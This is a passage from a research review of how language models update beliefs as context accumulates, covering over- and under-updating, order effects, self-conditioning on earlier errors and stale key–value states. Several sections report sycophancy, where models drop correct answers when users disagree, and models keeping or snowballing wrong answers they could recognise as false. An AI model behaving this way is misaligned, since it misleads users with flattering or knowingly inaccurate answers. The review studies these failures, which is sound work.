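$$b_{t+1}-b_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 b_t+\varepsilon_t$$

For a rational agent, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, which is entrenchment. A negative slope means they tend to weaken, as happens when the model updates too far on each batch of results and has to correct itself on the next.

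A second measure compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Suppose a belief in one of two options goes from 50% to 80%. By the study's measures, the movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.18. If the belief then returns to 50%, the total movement is 0.36 and the total reduction in uncertainty is zero. A rational agent's beliefs sometimes reverse like this, but on average their movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. At every step and with every version of the prompt, the models' beliefs moved too much by this measure, and their slopes were negative.

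Random error in measuring the beliefs can also look like overreaction, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. When the researchers added this kind of error to a simulated rational agent, its slope was −0.035. Their correction brought the slope back to 0.002, but the language models still overreacted after the same correction.

The first update was about three times the size of later ones, as the first few measurements largely replaced whatever the model knew about chemistry. But the models also kept proposing candidates close to those already listed in the prompt, even when their stated plan was to explore. They explored more when the researchers removed the list and let them use the data only through a statistical tool. Models can therefore overreact to new data and still stay too close to the existing context, since a result that has too much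 influence when it arrives can keep that influence once it is part of the history.

Accumulated text can also change a model's positions substantially, even when it contains no measurements. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model instead tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, the figure rose to 72.7%. Reading changed positions more slowly. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading political books and essays of up to 80,000 words. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), models shifted toward the texts' political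 leanings.

Geng and colleagues measured how far the models moved from their starting positions, but didn't compare this with how far an ideal observer would have moved. A good argument about a moral dilemma should have some effect, so the percentages alone don't show overreaction. The models also gave their first answers with nothing in the context, so the debates and books had only trained dispositions to overcome. The drift is better seen as an established context being formed. Testing whether the new position resists contradiction would require following the conservative books with progressive ones, or the reverse.

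### Claims with little behind them

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, a behaviour called sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this is largely ordinary updating on evidence, but with the evidence given the wrong weight. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings taught models to seek approval. The researchers took exam questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong option, and varied who made it. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is trying to please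 the user.

Shapira and colleagues judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. The office assistant should change the date after the building manager's email even if the move later goes ahead on 14 March. By the same standard, a model that switches to a correct answer because a user asserted it without any support has updated too much. Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as the ideal but don't calculate how far each answer should have moved. They base their judgment that the user's influence is excessive on clear cases, where a model knows the answer and the user offers no reason to doubt it.

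Low sycophancy can be a sign of low responsiveness. In a test where half the suggestions were correct and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 appears less sycophantic toward the user, but it distinguished less between the two sources. Whether 27% is too low depends on how confident the model was in its own answers and how often that confidence was justified.

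Sycophancy and updating from credible sources also depend partly on the same weights. In two small open-weight models, the researchers set 1,000 of several billion weights to zero, choosing them only for their role in sycophantic answers. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, while their other abilities stayed nearly the same. When the researchers instead selected weights for their role in updating from credible sources, about a third matched the first set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples.

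### The same evidence in a different order

Experimenters can also keep the evidence the same and change its order. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions from one correct and one incorrect document. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, although the difference was not significant for Qwen3.5-9B. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 also favoured whatever came first, but the effect was about five times as large in one wording condition as in another.

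In some other experiments, the item that came last had more influence. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), an image or speech recording that contradicted a text had more influence if it came after the text. Telling the models to trust the image over the text left most of this effect in place, and in some cases increased it. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models were generally better at following the more recent of two sources when it also came later in the prompt. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), the direction of the order effect varied across models, and the effect was smaller in models that reason before answering.

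*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both patterns with a single parameter. If *L* is the log-odds of an answer and Δ is what a new input would contribute by itself, the rule amounts to

$$L_{n+1}=(1+a)\,L_n+\Delta_{n+1}$$

When *a* is zero, this is Bayes' rule, and the order of the evidence makes no difference. When *a* is positive, each new input enlarges the existing lead, so early evidence gains influence, whereas a negative *a* makes early evidence lose influence. After ten more inputs, an item has 35% of its original influence if *a* is −0.1 and 2.6 times its original influence if *a* is +0.1. In the paper's arithmetic tasks, *a* was negative in every model.

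The parameter apparently has to take different values for the same model in different subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both favoured the first biomedical document, but both gave too much weight to later tosses in the written-out records of *Same Answer, Different Future*. The formula can describe this difference but doesn't explain why it occurs.

A contradiction can also disrupt a model in ways that a single parameter doesn't capture. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models points from an unknown curve one at a time and inserted one point that contradicted the rest. Accuracy dropped abruptly and confidence became unstable. The models recovered least when the contradiction came late, since fewer consistent points followed it. Even without a contradiction, their confidence usually fell and then rose again as points accumulated, and their predictions could change if the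 same points came in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, made the same final predictions whatever the order.

### What could explain the opposite results

The main experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Study | What the new input competes with | Form of the new input | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
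| Sadhu and colleagues | Earlier rules and the model's own last answer | One fact per turn, usually with no named source | Formal logic | Too little revision in most models |
| Naphade | The model's stored answer | Web passages, all in one prompt | Order should not matter | Slight advantage for a confirming passage placed first |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Earlier rounds of a game | One action per round | Bayes' rule | Response shrinks over time |
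| *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* | Chemical knowledge, then earlier results | Batches of measurements | Revisions should be unpredictable | Too much revision |
| Geng and colleagues | Positions stated with an empty context | Debate, persuasion or long texts | None | Large drift |
| Shapira and colleagues | The model's stored answer | A claim from a user or another source | Support available at the time | Unsupported claims count too much |

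Models tend to give way most readily when new text conflicts with something they learned in training, as in the debates, the false claims about exam questions and the large first update in biochemistry. They resist more clearly when it conflicts with earlier text, as in the games and the rule conversations. But in the coin experiments, models gave new tosses too much weight even though the competing evidence was also in the context. The later updates in biochemistry, which competed with earlier results in the prompt, were closer to correct but still too large.

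The strength of the evidence may explain more. A single exception settles the question about the Zibber, but a single toss is very weak evidence, so a model that revises moderately in both cases will underreact to the exception and overreact to the toss. The biochemistry paper cites earlier card-drawing experiments in which people showed this pattern and language models also overreacted to weak signals. The pattern would explain how Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, could give too much weight to new tosses in a record and still miss 69% of the contradicting updates in default reasoning. It can't explain the games, where an action is equally strong evidence in every round but has less effect on the model in later rounds.

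Reasoning before answering nearly removed Qwen3-32B's gap on the default reasoning task, just as it nearly removed the errors in the coin task. In both tasks, the model can calculate the right answer by writing out the steps. The biochemistry models also reasoned at length but still overreacted. No short calculation gives the correct belief in their task, so they had to judge how much weight to give a few noisy measurements. Some of the resistance that Sadhu and colleagues measured is therefore probably a failure to work out what an update implies, which causes no error when the update is a supporting one.

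The findings on length are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In the games, each new action moved the model less as the history grew. In the reading experiments, longer conservative texts produced more total drift. A long run of agreeing text can move a model far from where it started even if each additional page adds little. A single contradicting page after such a run, as in the office correspondence, could have little effect, but none of these experiments tested that situation directly.

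The models Shapira and colleagues tested followed experts more than users, and users more than unnamed third parties. The updates in the rule conversations mostly had no named source, which might have weakened them. They also contradicted something the model had just said, and models tend to defend their own answers. Neither difference obviously explains GPT-5.1's results. It got only 3.5% of the contradicting updates right in default reasoning but 71% in inheritance, though both tasks included unattributed facts and its own earlier answers. The wording of the instructions is the most likely remaining cause. Rerunning the default-reasoning conversations with a clear definition of "no", and scoring the turns that go from "no" to "yes", would show how much of the gap, if any, is due to resistance.

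## How a model's own earlier answers bias what follows

Much of the text in a long context is the model's own, and the model processes it like any other text. Suppose the office assistant starts the checklist with a 55% estimate that the move is on 14 March. It has to write some date, so it writes "14 March". The checklist now states that date without indicating the 45% chance that it is wrong, and later lines build on it.

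The assistant's earlier answer of 14 March would tell an ideal observer nothing new, because the assistant got the date from emails that are still in its context. Given those emails, it was as likely to write "14 March" if the move is really on the 21st as if it is on the 14th, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of one. Treating the answer as a further reason to believe in 14 March counts the same emails twice. However, if the model reasoned at length and the software then deleted the reasoning, the model should give the answer some weight, because it may be the only record of useful work.

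### Mistakes a model can recognise elsewhere

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early description of the problem in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with another false claim. In separate tests, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so ignorance can't explain most of them. The researchers called this pattern hallucination snowballing because one early error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

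*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The increase was 1.28-fold in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 2.85-fold in the largest, with 8 billion. Difficult topics would produce such runs even if no claim influenced the next. When the analysis covered only responses that contained both kinds of claim, the factors fell to 1.08 and 1.71. This only partly controls for difficulty, since one part of a topic can be harder for a model than another.

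Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract their own wrong answers unprompted. They collected wrong answers that conflicted with what the same model said when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her directly. The researchers put the wrong answer back after the original question and let the model continue. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these answers.

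Llama-3.1-8B sometimes failed to retract a wrong answer because it stopped too soon. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, it ended its reply right after the answer in 74% of cases. Adding the word "is" after the name made it continue, and the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 57%. The extra word made no difference on questions about the children of celebrities.

To look for another cause, Yang and Jia trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated questions. When they applied it to the models' own answers, it predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than whether the answer was correct. The models' hidden states seemed to represent many of the wrong answers as true when the models wrote them. Shifting those states towards "incorrect" raised the retraction rate above 70%, but the models then retracted right answers too.

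The researchers also tested which part of the attention mechanism carried this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Copying the altered attention weights into an unaltered model changed little, but copying the altered value vectors, which hold the content that attention passes on, reproduced the full effect on one set of questions and about three fifths of it on the other. The effect therefore depended more on what the model had stored about its answer than on how strongly it attended to that answer.

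Fine-tuning raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted to 85% on one set of questions and 90% on the other, so training can reduce the model's reluctance to retract. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these often retract answers already, so the low rates they found in other models shouldn't be applied to reasoning models.

### Keeping an answer that stays in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much seeing its own earlier answer raises a model's confidence in that answer. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the answer and its probability. A second prompt repeated the exchange, with the answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The model can't remember an answer hidden this way, as a human participant could. The second prompt also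 included advice from another, fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

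In the same experiment, Gemma also made the opposite error, giving too much weight to advice that disagreed with its answer. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's. In this example, a shift that large would lower confidence to 27% and reverse the answer. Advice that agreed moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice on a two-choice question is worthless, changed Gemma's answer more than half the time when its initial confidence was below 77%.

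When the model could see its earlier answer, two errors largely cancelled out. Seeing the answer boosted its confidence, but after the researchers subtracted that boost, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. The model's final confidence was about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. In an ordinary chat, where earlier answers are always visible, a model can therefore respond to disagreement about as much as it should while making two large errors.

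Jeripity Venkata's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with these findings, but they do not isolate the effect of a visible answer or compare it with an ideal observer.

### Answering before the facts are in

A model can also answer before it has the information it needs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The last message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours. This message therefore conflicts with the established context, which includes the model's own premature answer.

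The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces. Putting the same pieces in a list in one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause. For two models, the researchers also tried repeating the information, with these average scores on four of the tasks:

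| How the user gives the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All at once, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, repeating all earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, restating everything at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss and slightly less of GPT-4o-mini's. The final message then contained the same information as the single list, but the scores were still 14 and 18 points lower than with the list, so something in the preceding conversation must account for the difference. The models' own attempts are an obvious candidate, but the user's fragments and the conversation's much greater length could also have contributed.

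When a model repeated the same task, receiving it in pieces each time, its best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. This spread is consistent with early guesses influencing later answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deteriorated about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to include more assumptions about what the user wanted.

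Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the information came in pieces, with drops ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. To test the effect of the models' own words directly, the researchers replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", then had the model write its final answer again.

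The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks with a single right answer, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software functions but fell by 13 for writing code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is useful. The small average gain therefore reflects both the harm done by bad replies and the help given by good ones. Some of the corrected answers might also have been right on an ordinary second attempt, since the models' answers sometimes varied even at the least random setting.

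In real conversations, a model's earlier replies also seem less useful than their length suggests. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary and found that response quality often matched or exceeded that with the full text. In one conversation, a user first asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a UMAP setting that caused a bug when the old code was in its context, but wrote correct code when it wasn't. The main experiment used replies stored in the chat logs, many of which other models may have written, so the example doesn't show that a model's own replies influence it more than another model's would.

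Researchers disagree about why models commit to answers early. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models do so because they misjudge what the user intends, not because they lack the ability to solve the task. Results in *Found in Conversation* (2026) fit that view. Training models to wait until they had enough information raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%.

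### A history full of errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task simple enough for them to write the model's history themselves. This let them control how many mistakes the history contained, which Laban and colleagues could not do. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of common words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

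If a model gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. The number of steps at which that chance falls to *s* is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that was 99% accurate at every step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. In this test, accuracy per step declined as the task went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of having made no errors.

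The decline in accuracy could come from the length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so length alone was not a serious problem for them. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell steadily, even in these large models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

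A plausible reason is that models learn to predict the next token in a text. A record of many wrong sums is evidence that the next sum will be wrong too, so a wrong answer can be a good prediction of how the text continues. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Hiding older turns also helped a model that did not reason, while telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results.

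This result comes from a different task than the finding that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost in conversation, which may be why the two seem to conflict. In the running sum, the model has everything it needs at each turn and can ignore its earlier answers. The conversations require it to combine scattered information and separate what the user said from its own assumptions.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) narrowed this result by finding that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could reliably maintain a counter that rose by one each turn. The running sum is harder because each turn requires the model to do a lookup and add a two-digit number. For agents, which act on files and websites, Sinha and colleagues estimated that 20% to 48% of failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, based on their own reading of failure annotations.

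An agent's errors can also persist outside its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from artificial histories that aren't connected to an environment. If an agent has saved a document in the wrong folder, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the document where it is and removes the agent's record of what went wrong.

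### Any text, or only its own?

Two explanations fit most of these results. Models may favour continuations that agree with the preceding text, whoever wrote it, or they may give extra weight to text marked as their own. The wrong totals in the running-sum task and the premature answers in the conversations both appeared in the model's own turns, so neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

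Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model sticks to its earlier answer simply to keep its output consistent with the text. They told Gemma 3 12B that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. If consistency explained the bias, the model should still have changed the answer less often when it was visible. It changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the bias had disappeared. An ideal observer would tend to give another model's answer more weight than its own earlier one, since the other model's answer may be new evidence while its own is not.

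In a further control, a task about even and odd numbers, the model changed the visible answer in 8.8% of cases when it was the model's own and in 74.5% when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one, so the model was not just copying. In another control, the bias remained when the cities were fictitious and their latitudes were in the prompt, so it does not depend on a conflict with parametric knowledge.

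The attribution test covered only one fairly small model and one kind of question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers some indirect support. Models told they were ChatGPT or Gemini gave higher ratings to candidates or software matching that identity in 20 of 24 tests. This suggests a label alone can affect a model's judgement, but the tests did not involve the models' own earlier answers.

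Text that isn't labelled as the model's own can be just as influential. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong answers, presented either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Accuracy on spatial maths problems fell by 39% with the user's suggestion and 37% with the model's supposed reply. On coding problems, it fell by 45% and 36% respectively, even though the supposed reply appeared five times and the suggestion once. On controversial questions, however, the supposed reply reversed more of the models' stances (28%) than the user's view did (18%).

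These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authorship, because a user's suggestion also influences the model, as in Shapira and colleagues' tests. They do show that a wrong answer can harm the model's later answers even when it isn't labeled as the model's own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4% lower. These are relative drops, so a fall from 80% to 28% would count as 65%. Yet when Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the errors they still missed may have been beyond their knowledge, whereas the planted errors were often obvious.

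Besides the label, the design also changes where the model starts writing. The model begins a new reply after an error in the user's message, but continues partway through its own reply when the error is there. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

Training data could reconcile the two explanations. In five datasets commonly used to train models without reasoning, Tsui found that the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. Two datasets of reasoning text had medians of 30 and 170 such words. A model trained on the first kind of data rarely sees an assistant reverse itself, so it may have learned to continue with its own answer. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the loss by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training, which suggests that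 the model keeps its answer more because it tends to continue earlier text than because it favors that answer.

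## How an earlier reading stays in the model's stored states

Adding "Wait" after an error can make a model continue differently, but the error stays in the context, along with the hidden states the model computed for it. The pages that give 14 March as the date of the office move also stay, with their hidden states. Every token after the manager's sentence on page 39 can still draw on what the model stored when 14 March was the only date in the context.

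### Why a correction cannot reach back

In each layer, an attention head turns a token's hidden state into two vectors, a key and a value. The head compares each later token with the key to set an attention weight, which determines how much of the value the later token receives. The model keeps both vectors in the key–value cache for the rest of the task. Since a token's state depends only on the text up to that token, recomputing it after a later correction would give the same result.

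When the model reaches page 39, its cache already holds keys and values for every earlier mention of "14 March". The model adds entries for the manager's sentence, but nothing in the earlier entries marks that date as outdated.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that in standard attention, every entry in the cache takes part in every computation, and no mechanism selectively inhibits stale entries. A head can still give an entry a weight close to zero, so the old date may have no noticeable effect. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) notes that later tokens cannot revise a value at the position where the user mentioned it, but the model can still work out the current value at the position where it acts. The architecture guarantees that the old reading stays stored, but experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it when processing later text.

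### The deer that nobody hunted

Ding ran such an experiment with sentences like *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*. Linguists call these garden-path sentences because they lead the reader to one interpretation, here that the man hunted the deer, and then rule it out.

After each sentence, Ding gave the model a new fragment that shared no content words with it, and measured whether the model treated the noun in the fragment as an object:

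$$L=\log\frac{P(\textit{While the nurse washed the baby})}{P(\textit{While the nurse washed, the baby})}$$

A higher *L* means that the model expects the baby to be what the nurse washed, rather than the start of a new clause. If *L* rises after the deer sentence, the abandoned reading might be responsible, but the model might also be copying a writer who leaves out commas, or responding to the verb *hunted*. Ding therefore compared four versions of the first sentence:

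| Verb | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Can take an object | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Cannot take an object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

The leftover effect of the abandoned reading, which Ding calls the residue, is

$$A=(L_{\text{hunted}}-L_{\text{slept}})-(L_{\text{hunted,}}-L_{\text{slept,}})$$

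where the commas in the second bracket mark the versions with a comma. Each bracket compares sentences with the same punctuation, so a general habit of omitting commas cancels out, and so does any effect of the verb that doesn't depend on the comma. Only the top left sentence makes the deer look hunted.

Across 22 models, the residue averaged 0.72 nats, which means the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds (*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05) that the model would treat the next noun as an object. A 20% chance, for example, would rise to 34%. The residue was 76% as large as the effect of Ding's comparison sentence, in which the deer really is the object, *While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods*. The residue was positive in all 22 models, both on these sentences and on a second set, where the median was smaller, at 0.36 nats.

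This design leaves a gap because a model could learn to omit commas only after verbs that can take objects. Ding checked by replacing *the deer* with *they*, which cannot be an object. If the missing comma were all that mattered, *While the man hunted they ran into the woods* should have had the same effect as the original, but the original raised *L* by 0.47 nats more, about two thirds of the full residue. The string *hunted the deer* did not account for most of the effect by itself either. In *While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods*, where the deer cannot be the object, the median effect was 12% of the original, although it exceeded half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

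### An opposite effect from the same sentence

The model also correctly learns from the deer sentence that this writer may start a new clause without a comma. Ding measured this by the model's surprise at *cried* in *While the nurse washed the baby cried*. A leftover object reading should increase the surprise, and learning from the earlier sentence should reduce it. On average the two effects almost cancelled, leaving a net effect of 0.05 nats.

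They depended on different things, however. In all 22 models, the leftover effect was larger when the model had more strongly predicted an object after *hunted*. In 21 of 22, the more surprising *ran* was, the less surprising *cried* was later. Sentences differ in many ways besides surprise, so Ding also kept the beginning of each sentence fixed and changed only how it continued. In the three models that had shown the pattern clearly enough to predict a result, a more surprising continuation again reduced the later surprise. In two models that had not shown the pattern, the continuation made almost no difference.

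The opposite effects can hide each other in ordinary measurements. When Ding had Llama-3.1-70B complete fragments such as *While the nurse washed*, it wrote an object 17.6 percentage points less often after garden-path sentences than after versions with a comma, as if it had overcorrected. But models completed the fragment with another garden-path sentence in up to 29% of cases, and these count as having no object. Excluding them reveals the earlier reading, since all 12 models then wrote an object more often after a garden-path sentence, by a median of 10 points.

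### Finding where each effect sits

Ding used activation patching to identify which stored states carried the old reading. Ding replaced the states of *the deer* with states for the same words from the comma version, where the deer is already the subject, and let the model continue from the altered context. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only about 1% of the residue remained, with a margin of error of up to 22%. The average across nine models was 37%. When Ding instead replaced the states of *ran into the woods*, the average residue did not change, but the residue nearly doubled in the two largest models, presumably because the replacement removed the opposing effect.

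Swapping states could itself disrupt the model, so Ding also swapped in states for *the deer* from a context that began with an unrelated sentence about a quiet morning but led to the same reading of *the deer* as an object. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the loss in the main test came from removing the old reading. This is the clearest evidence that unrevised states matter, because the models still used them when processing later text, even though newer states reflected the correct reading.

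The evidence is less complete about how those states encode the reading. A probe of the noun's states could tell object from subject with at least 96% accuracy in all seven models tested. Ding then shifted the states along the direction the probe had found. Only three models showed a larger drop in the residue than they did after random shifts, so the probe had found only part of the encoding.

### A meeting moved to Monday

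In a garden-path sentence, the grammar itself rules out the earlier reading. Ding also tested explicit corrections, such as *The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday.* The model then had to continue *To confirm, the meeting is on*. Any mention of Thursday might make the model more likely to answer "Thursday", so the first sentence of the control put a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting.

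Compared with the control, the withdrawn statement shifted eight of nine models towards the old value by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, which multiplied the odds of Thursday over Monday by 1.8 to 10. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted away from the old value by 2.2 nats. Its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, shifted towards it by 1.35 nats. Both versions have the same architecture and neither can revise its stored states, so architecture alone cannot determine the direction of the shift.

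An ideal observer might show some of this pull too. Suppose one correction in a hundred is wrong and the first statement was right. Thursday then has a 1% chance. In the control, where no one said the meeting was on Thursday, the same 1% is spread over six other days, so Thursday gets a sixth of it. Thursday's odds in the two cases differ by a factor of six, or 1.8 nats, which is about the size of the typical pull. Ding's result shows that a withdrawn value keeps some influence, but not that the influence is too large.

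To trace how the old value reached the answer, Ding blocked attention between chosen parts of the text. Blocking the answer's access to the correction increased the pull toward the old value in all nine models, as expected. In six of them, blocking the answer's access to the original statement had surprisingly little effect, and the pull disappeared only when no later position could attend to that statement. In these six models, the old value reached the answer through the states of later text, including the correcting sentence. In the other three, Llama-3.1-70B and the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, the answer drew on the original statement directly, and blocking that route at least halved the pull.

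So newly added states can also contain the old information. To process *Correction: The meeting is on Monday*, a model has to attend to what the sentence corrects, and it can store the old value again as it does so. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) suggests that this may take very few layers. Tokens that follow a name need to attend to it in only one or two layers to store, in their own keys and values, information that the model later needs to copy the name.

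Another of Ding's tests contradicted the prediction recorded in advance. If the pull arises because the model stores *Thursday* before processing the correction, a warning before the statement should weaken the pull. Ding replaced the statement's stored states with states from a text that put *Mistake:* in front of the same statement. In the eight models that had shown a pull, between 72% and 108% of it remained. The timing of the correction therefore explains the deer example much better than the meeting example. An earlier comma would have changed the role held in the states of *the deer*, but the states of *Thursday* may hold the day whether or not a warning comes first.

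Dokme and Heck studied longer dialogues in which users state requirements for a database search and sometimes change them. They found that models gave a replaced value less weight but still used it. They built 214 pairs of dialogues that mentioned the same value at the same position and differed only in a closing cue, which either kept the value or replaced it. Blocking attention to the mention lowered the value's log-odds by an average of 14.66 when the value was still current and 6.31 when it had been replaced. A drop of 6.31 cuts the odds by a factor of about 550. Dokme and Heck note that some loss is inevitable when a model can no longer see the only mention of a value, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either one.

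The discount also seemed to weaken as the conversation continued. Right after a change, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, the difference had disappeared in four models, and the other four depended more on the old mention. These results may exaggerate the problem, because by then a model could be getting the new value from later states. Still, passing a test right after a correction is weak evidence that a model would pass several turns later in the same conversation.

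### Many old values against one new one

A log that records a patient's blood pressure every few minutes leaves hundreds of outdated readings in the context to compete with the latest one, whereas a single correction leaves only one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier material makes later material harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models for it with a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 successive values, and the model had to give the last value for every category.

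Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. At first, the wrong answers were mostly values that came just before the last one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually the models also produced values that had never appeared. Telling a model to forget everything so far about a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates. It also made errors cluster on the values just before the instruction, so the instruction meant to clear the old values seems to have drawn attention to some of them.

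Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same length and asked about fewer categories. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46, so length can't be the only cause. But the number of old values didn't change either, so the result is mainly evidence about the difficulty of reporting many answers at once. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a better control. It kept every value in place but renamed the variables in the earlier lines, so that the old values no longer competed for the same name. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on texts without competing values. On texts with them, 331 of its 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

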